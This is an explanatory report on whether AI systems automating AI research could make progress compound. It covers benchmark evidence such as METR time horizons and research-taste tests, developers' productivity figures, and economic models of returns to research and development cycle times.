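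Models are improving at forecasting results, which saves computing time because researchers can skip experiments whose outcomes are predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. The models' error was about halfway between that of a naive forecaster, which repeats the previous score, and that of a perfect forecaster, which would still make some error because training is partly random. Agents show less insight into their own proposals. In Kanke's study, their predictions were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five experiment plans.

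The best evidence on how well AI can choose the next step in a live investigation comes from Anthropic. The company took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked human mistakes, neither figure shows that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The increase between the two models, which were released about five months apart, is more informative, though it still depends on a Claude model's opinion of Claude's suggestions.

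People still make the larger decisions, such as whether a result deserves a full training run. Mistakes in these decisions cost far more, and the decisions come up too rarely for anyone to collect a sample of 129.

### How to read the developers' figures

In fall 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and people still have to define the tasks, which is the hardest step.

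OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the system would choose what to study and need less human help to run its experiments. OpenAI says the system would still work under human supervision, so reaching the target would not amount to full RSI.

The company also reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by converting agents' running time into eight-hour days, so the figure doesn't measure research output, although Kahn's article presents it as more than three days of output. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total, as do four agents trying versions of the same fix. On the human side, OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.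 Agents have become a large part of the workforce by hours, but the ratio is almost no guide to how much they get done.

Anthropic's 80% figure measures how much of the code its engineers accepted was written by Claude. It doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or how long people spent checking it. The share can also rise without Claude replacing any human work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. An engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic lists them among work that would not otherwise have been done.

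Success rates are closer to what matters, but neither the tasks nor the judge is independent of the company. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. The rate could also rise because employees learn what agents do well and give them more of that work, or fall because employees become more ambitious. None of these figures measures the effect on the overall pace of progress, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put at roughly a doubling.

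### METR's time horizons

Outside tests avoid some of these problems because the tester chooses the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. Testers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and find the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people two hours. It may finish those tasks in minutes, and it may fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

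Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a human work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

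Models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task is especially relevant to AI research because a laboratory has trouble improving a new ability it cannot measure.

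METR has the same difficulty. Its earlier tasks had become too easy by the time it tested Mythos Preview, so it could only put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. Calibrating fifty 32-hour tasks by having two experts attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, so METR has to estimate the human time for many of its longest tasks. High reliability is also hard to measure. METR (2026) pointed out in January that if 2% of tasks are broken, every model will appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

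Independent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

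A constant doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

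Measurements from real work are the biggest challenge to the horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's internal horizon at that success rate was about 12 minutes.

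Part of this gap may come from the demanding 80% threshold. Some real requests are vague or impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of short requests fail for such reasons, the 80% horizon will be tiny however capable the agent is. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours for unaided work at OpenAI, which is much longer than 12 minutes but still far below a work week. METR's horizon seems to be a fair guide to how fast models are improving on tasks with a clear finish, but it seems to be a poor way to judge how long a researcher can leave an agent alone.

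### The dispute over research judgment

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. Full RSI requires AI to make those choices without people, so whether AI will acquire taste matters a great deal.

The way models learn is one reason to expect a lasting barrier. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which is easy to supply for code and mathematics but not for a research direction whose value may take a year to become clear. The tests fit this explanation fairly well. Models do best when they get a score within minutes, worse when they have to guess what the score measures, and close to chance when the only standard is expert opinion. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might never give models the judgment of a great researcher. In that case, progress would need a new idea,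 perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models.

Anthropic also suggests, more optimistically, that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next, and an agent that completes a week-long task has made many of them well. On this view, judgment should improve as time horizons lengthen. TasteVal's rapid doubling and the rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test both support this argument.

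All of this evidence concerns only choices within a problem that somebody else has set. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, which may improve more slowly. They also attribute most of the progress on their tasks to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and warn that the trend may slow if further gains require new ideas. But they note that laboratories may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If the recent gains are a by-product of general progress, deliberate training might speed them up.

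Taste may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and Anthropic says that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a laboratory with cheap agents could run ten ordinary experiments in place of one inspired choice. TasteVal gives a rough estimate of how much extra chip time makes up for weaker taste. A model with half the expert's multiplier needs twice the chip time to reach the same result.

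Substituting a large number of experiments for research taste uses up experiment compute, and extra chips only partly replace time. A larger cluster can run more experiments in each round, but it doesn't produce the results needed to plan the next round any sooner. The approach also depends on an evaluator that can identify the best results. It works well for making a training run cheaper or raising a known score, which covers a large part of AI development, but it helps much less with deciding what to measure. Partial RSI could therefore make a lot of progress without much taste, while full RSI probably could not.

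### Gains that would close the remaining gaps

Some of the gaps seem to be matters of habit. Agents could repeat an experiment with different seeds before trusting a small improvement, and a harness could require it. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something similar when they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list the conditions for stopping a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero.

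People would save more time if they had to intervene less often on tasks of four to eight hours than if running hours increased again. Interventions seem likely to fall soon, since success rates at both OpenAI and Anthropic rose through the first half of 2026. This is less certain for the difficult inference code, where the failure rate is 75%.

Building a trustworthy measure for a messy problem is a bigger step, because it would let agents turn open-ended research into the kind of task they already do well. Models show early signs of progress. When the scoring function was hidden, Claude Opus 5.0 often assembled test sets from public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

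Models may take longer to learn to forecast experimental results. If the trend in TasteVal continues, they will close 90% of the gap to the best possible forecast around October 2030, more than two years after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. There is no comparable trend for choosing which problem to work on. The most useful advance there might be a large record of research directions and their outcomes, including failures, for models to train on. Kanke has released the forecasts and outcomes for all 415 experiments, but each experiment ran for at most 45 minutes on a chip, while a research agenda takes months or years to succeed or fail.

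## When improvement feeds on itself and when it dies out

Even if agents could carry out every step of AI research, progress might not speed up, because research tends to get harder as a field advances. Gains compound only if the systems' ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists have long compared these two rates in other industries, and one of their standard equations gives a precise condition for compounding.

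### The research equation

The equation comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. For AI, researchers write it like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, developers need half the computing power to reach a given level of capability. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

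The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may pursue the same idea without knowing it, and large groups spend more of their time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 30% each time A doubles. Whenever β is above zero, the growth rate declines unless the workforce grows.

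Growth stays steady when labor (L) increases just fast enough to offset the difficulty, so that efficiency (A) grows λ/β times as fast as labor. That ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.4, efficiency doubles 1.4 times whenever labor doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes this definition to a 2020 study of research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

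### Letting AI supply the labor

Suppose AI now does all the research, and the developer's stock of computing power, C, stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labor therefore equals C × A, and putting that in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate increases as A rises. When r equals 1, λ equals β and A grows exponentially. When r is below 1, λ is smaller than β, so the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises.

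*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intelligence explosion need not happen if ideas become harder to find too quickly. Good's argument for an explosion left this condition out.

In the model, extra efficiency is equivalent to having more researchers, not smarter ones. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion in the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

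However, extra copies may add less than they do in the model. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to the same project cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' first gains were cheap, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If AI labor generally behaved like this, λ would be much lower for AI than for people, but one task is weak evidence for that.

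The equation also leaves out the time it takes to train each new model, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) study in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

### Ten doublings with three values of β

Small differences in β eventually have large effects. In the table, whose values are illustrative, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

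| β | r | First three doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 17 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 18 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 20 months | 15 months | 100 months |

After three doublings, software is eight times as efficient, but the accelerating case is only about three months ahead of the fading one, so an observer with rough measurements could easily confuse them. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. Crossing the threshold therefore need not look dramatic. With r at 1.2, the pace of progress doubles after ten doublings of efficiency.

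Fast progress isn't evidence of compounding either. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the fading case would complete all ten doublings in about 17 months, long before the accelerating case in the table does.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about 90 months, so the equation, taken literally, predicts infinite efficiency after seven and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use the equation expect it to describe part of the process and to stop being accurate long before then.

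### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. They measure efficiency by how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to match an older result. Research effort is harder to measure because companies publish little about it, so estimates often rely on the number of people who write papers in a field.

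*GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, reports that Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. That is above the threshold, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls their evidence inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) re-examined the question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of returns in three subfields of AI ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, as reported by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also tried data on laboratories' own inputs. When they accounted for the computing power that experiments need, effective returns fell about threefold,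 to below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, mainly staff and chips, both triple each year. They also list two estimates of efficiency growth that cover more of the development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, those would give returns of about 1.1 and 2.1.

Counting authors can bias the result in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas contributed, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This matters if the two groups grew at different rates. The estimates also use the efficiency of training a model, but the argument depends on the efficiency of running one, which affects how many AI researchers a developer can run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and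 running.

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast an explosion would be. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last. Within about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

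A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the rate less than double. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 37 months. It also requires efficiency to improve about a millionfold, compared with a few hundredfold in the original example, and software might reach its limits before then.

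### Forethought's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine estimates like these with uncertainty about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software can improve. Their simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. It assumes that computing power then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check safety or understand the results.

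Each run of the simulation draws four numbers at random:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Exponent on parallel labor | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |

The last exponent corresponds to λ, but it is smaller because it also accounts for labor's limited share in research that needs experiments. Davidson and Houlden adjust r in the same way.

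They find a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a roughly 20% chance of at least ten. The chance of three years of progress within four months is about 40%. These years are measured at the recent rate of overall progress, from software and hardware combined. The simulation assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software gains.

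Much of this compression could happen without any compounding. An eightfold speedup that held steady for a year would produce eight years of software progress, which the simulation counts as four years of overall progress. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speedup, which comes partly from a survey of five researchers and partly from a simple economic model. Compounding matters more for the ten-year result, which also requires software to be far from its limits.

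Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an initial estimate of 1.4, which comes from the research institute Epoch AI's data on computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer try ideas on ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

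The adjustments are based on judgment and change the estimate by large factors in both directions, but they nearly cancel out, so the final figure is close to the data. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of accelerating progress at about 60%. This follows almost directly from the range they chose for r, because 58% of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they sample from. They have little confidence in the specific numbers, and they consider the distance to software's limits especially uncertain.

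### The recursive reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reached a similar threshold by a different route. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, he treats improvements somewhat as epidemiologists treat infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case, and improvement compounds if each gain in research ability leads to a larger one in the next round. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is:

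R = χ × a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly an increase in AI capability could raise later research productivity. Only a fraction, χ (chi), of that potential survives testing, integration, training and deployment. Frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below.

The two formulations agree in the simplest case, where capability is the logarithm of A and AI does all the research with no delay. Then σ equals β and χ × a equals λ, so R equals r.

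The fraction χ can be high while people still take part in the loop, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of its ideas fail testing, so it does not measure autonomy. Hiring more staff or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R, just as a shorter first doubling would shift every row of the table above without changing r.

Burtsev illustrates the threshold with several scenarios. Without feedback, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human ability across a broad range of tasks, after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner. With somewhat stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 but falls back well before AGI, and superintelligence arrives after about 25 years. In the most extreme scenario, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months.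 Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behavior, so the dates are not forecasts.

He also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. One laboratory's advance improves another's tools, and some of the benefit eventually returns to the first. An estimate of r from a single company's data could miss this part of the feedback.

### Software progress and growing scale

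Nearly all estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew quickly. If new algorithms worked well only because developers could run them on larger clusters, some of the gains counted as software progress depended on hardware. The model holds computing power fixed, so the true r would be lower than these estimates.

There is good evidence that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The Transformer, for example, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little. If research inputs triple each year, the two rates imply returns of about 0.4 and 0.8, both below the threshold. Similarly, in the estimates Davidson and Houlden use for image recognition, efficiency doubled every nine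 months in one analysis and every 16 months in another that held capability fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose training compute is 100 units. Raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Even a large number of AI researchers could then produce much better algorithms without increasing capability, because the developer would lack the hardware to use them.

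However, past progress may have depended on scale because researchers expected scale to grow. A company about to build a much larger cluster has little reason to look for algorithms that work best on a small one. If new chips stopped arriving, people or AI systems could focus their research on using existing hardware better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A frontier developer would also start with today's large clusters, so the low figure for small-scale training is probably too pessimistic. Nobody has tested how much progress this research would make.

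In practice, developers keep adding computing power. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and those lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could make the whole system accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though they expect the economic loop to be slower.

### How long r could stay above 1

Returns to research (r) must eventually fall below 1, because no algorithm can get unlimited performance from a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines by the same amount with every doubling of software performance and reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress then slows, although it may still be much faster than today's for some time.

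AI may also use up some of the easy improvements before it can do all the research, so r might be lower when full automation arrives than it is now. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of the simulation with gradual automation to allow for this, and their overall conclusion stayed the same.

But there are two reasons to think improvement could keep compounding. Davidson and Houlden adjust r upward to account for improvements made after pretraining, which most estimates leave out. A new architecture or training method could also lead to a new supply of ideas. In Burtsev's model, such a breakthrough raises the limit and immediately increases R, so compounding could come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

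A more basic reason to doubt that r would stay constant is that a developer with millions of AI researchers would be far outside the range in which researchers have tested these equations. Chan and colleagues note that those tests used industries that had human workforces and grew by a few percent a year. Some problems have to be solved in order, so the millionth AI researcher might contribute almost nothing, however favorable r had been in the past.

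### Partial automation

Progress can compound without full automation. Suppose that doubling software efficiency increases total research labor by only a fraction, s, of a doubling, because people still do part of the work. Progress then accelerates if r × s is greater than 1. With an r of 1.2, s has to exceed 0.83, while with an r of 1.9 it only has to exceed 0.53. The value of s can rise as agents take over more tasks, or fall if the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck.

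Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition for partial automation by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that if the return to research is 1, progress accelerates on its own when each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

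The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect each additional point to have a larger effect, so an average over the whole period may understate the current value.

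The comparison is very sensitive to the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Partial automation can also produce only a temporary acceleration. If two stages of training each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress also soon stops when there is little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call these accelerations "growth spurts" and expect larger ones where results are easy to check.

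A growth spurt can last longer if AI learns to improve the stage that was holding it back. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. There is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so the model shows only that this outcome is possible.

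### What a measurement can settle

Ord argues that a measurement of r above 1 would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. An explosion in his strictest sense, where capability heads toward infinity by a fixed date, depends on how progress responds at every level of capability, but measurements cover only a limited range. Growth that is strong now could fade, or later growth could be strong enough to make up for a weak start.

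Ord gives the example of an AI system whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under Jones's equation with constant exponents, a growth rate that rises like this makes capability infinite in finite time. But if the rate instead keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability remains finite at every date. The first three months look the same in both cases, so the two forecasts differ only because they assume different curves.

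Another difficulty is that the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Software efficiency is less ambiguous because it has a natural unit, the computing power needed for a given result, though it doesn't directly measure intelligence.

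Ord's argument is convincing about where the process ends, but local measurements are still useful because they can show whether each gain currently makes the next one come faster. Ord accepts a value above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below it as limited evidence against one. A developer that found strong compounding over three generations of models would have good reason to expect the fourth sooner, but much less reason to expect the trend to continue all the way to superintelligence.

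Developers could greatly improve such measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as much of either. They also ask companies to publish how much they spend on running AI agents for research, because they found no public data on this.

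## How shorter development cycles change the pace

Software efficiency can double every year through many small, quick improvements or a few large, slow ones. The research equation doesn't distinguish between the two, because in it each gain starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, a better model can't help researchers until someone has trained and deployed it. In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Ord argues that this delay largely determines how explosive the process can become.

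### Cycle time and doubling time

Cycle time is the time one trip round the improvement loop takes, from a better system to the next better system. Ord calls it generation time, by analogy with population growth, the spread of disease and nuclear chain reactions. Doubling time is how long capability takes to double, so it depends on the size of each gain as well as the length of the cycle:

D = T / log₂(A₁/A₀)

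D is the doubling time, T is the cycle time, and A₀ and A₁ are capability at the start and end of the cycle. A six-month cycle that doubles capability and a year-long cycle that quadruples it both have a doubling time of six months.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Developers might be completing cycles faster, or each new model might be a bigger advance on the last, and it is hard to tell which from benchmark scores alone.

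Gains from a feedback loop arrive in steps, so their pace depends partly on how long each step takes. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises a step every tenth of a second. People rarely notice steps this short, but a step in AI development may last months.

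### Loops that last seconds and loops that last decades

AI research contains several loops, and their cycle times differ enormously. The durations below are rough.

| What AI improves | Cycle time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's harness | Seconds to hours | Writing a change and testing it |
| An existing model's weights | Hours to weeks | Further training, then evaluation |
| A newly pretrained model | Months | Experiments, the main training run, testing |
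| Chip designs | Years | Design, manufacture, installation |
| Chipmaking tools and factories | Years to decades | Invention and construction |

Among the harness loops, the Darwin Gödel Machine took roughly four hours per round, and AIDE² took about two hours per proposal.

Ord expects very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a tiny part of what makes a system good at AI research. The plateaus in harness experiments fit this. At the slow end, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on current chips, could take decades. If gains compound strongly within the next few years, it will probably be mainly through training new models.

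Improvements in one loop also help the others. For example, a better harness can help agents design the next pretraining run, but the new model can't contribute to research until that run ends.

### What release dates reveal

Anthropic's top models have appeared at shorter intervals. Claude Opus 3 appeared in March 2024, Opus 4 14 months later in May 2025, Opus 4.5 six months later in November 2025, and Mythos Preview five months later in April 2026. The interval is even shorter if every version counts as a new generation, because four models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7) followed Opus 4.5 in just under five months, an average of less than two months apart.

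Neither figure is a good estimate of cycle time. Developers can produce several releases from one pretraining run by changing the later training, so a new version doesn't always mean they have completed a full cycle. They can also run projects in parallel. If two teams each take six months to build a model and start three months apart, the company will release a model every three months, but its cycle time will still be six months.

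The feedback loop also starts before a model is released, because the developer's own staff can already use the model in their research. In its charts, Anthropic marks the date when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release date. In March 2026, a month before the release, the company polled 130 research staff about how much more they produced with the model. A developer could even stop releasing models while its internal loop sped up.

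Training durations would be more informative, but developers seldom publish them. One rare clue is that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026, though a start date alone doesn't reveal how long a run takes. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Until they do, outsiders can see from public records that models are arriving more often, but not how much of the change comes from a faster loop.

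### Why speeding up one stage has a limited effect

Suppose a new model takes six months to build: two for design and coding, three for training, and one for safety testing and review. Agents then make design and coding ten times as fast. Later, better algorithms halve the training time.

| Stage (months) | At the start | Coding 10 times as fast | Training also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and coding | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
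| Training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Testing and review | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Whole cycle | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The tenfold speedup shortens the cycle by less than a third. Even if design and coding were instant, the cycle would still take four months, making it only 1.5 times as fast. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction p of a cycle of length T and becomes s times as fast, the new cycle length is T × (1 − p + p/s).

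Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Employees also have far more ideas for projects and tools than the company can pursue.

The law limits how much a faster stage shortens the cycle, but a developer could instead keep the six-month schedule and do ten times as much design work in the same two months. Each model would then be a bigger advance on the last, and doubling time would fall even though cycle time stayed the same. The size of the advance would depend partly on whether the developer had enough chips to test the extra ideas.

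### When growth runs away

In the last section, the accelerating case reached infinite efficiency after seven and a half years because the equation has no minimum step. Ord worked out what happens when improvement comes in separate cycles that can change in length.

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. Capability reaches infinity by a fixed date only if both of these conditions hold:

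- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Without it, only a finite number of cycles can finish by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability stays finite. The second is necessary because the gains from infinitely many cycles can still add up to a finite total if they shrink fast enough.

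For infinitely many cycles to finish by some date, cycle times have to shrink towards zero quickly. If they last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 cycles finish within the first decade, and the number finished by any later date is still finite. Cycle times do shrink fast enough if each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

If development cycles have a minimum length, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, even if every cycle squares it, taking it from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million. Its doubling time still approaches zero in this case, which is why Ord warns against using doubling time to predict runaway growth. If cycles shrink quickly enough, capability can become infinite in a finite time even when each cycle adds only the same small amount.

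Ord illustrates runaway growth with a model that he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and do all the work needed to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes 24 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 12 months, the third takes six, and the infinite series finishes within 48 months. The series would never finish if each cycle took at least a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

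| Doublings completed | Speed | Month, with no floor | Month, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8× | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32× | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576× | just under 48 | 61.5 |

The two cases are identical for almost four years. Without the floor, the twentieth doubling takes about two minutes. The floor prevents speed from becoming infinite, but speed still doubles every month after the cases diverge, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

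Ord thinks there is likely some minimum cycle time, and he describes how progress might then unfold. At first, capability grows exponentially at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once cycle time nears its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each cycle still multiplies capability by the same factor. Eventually it levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. If each cycle only added a fixed amount, growth near the minimum cycle time would be linear.

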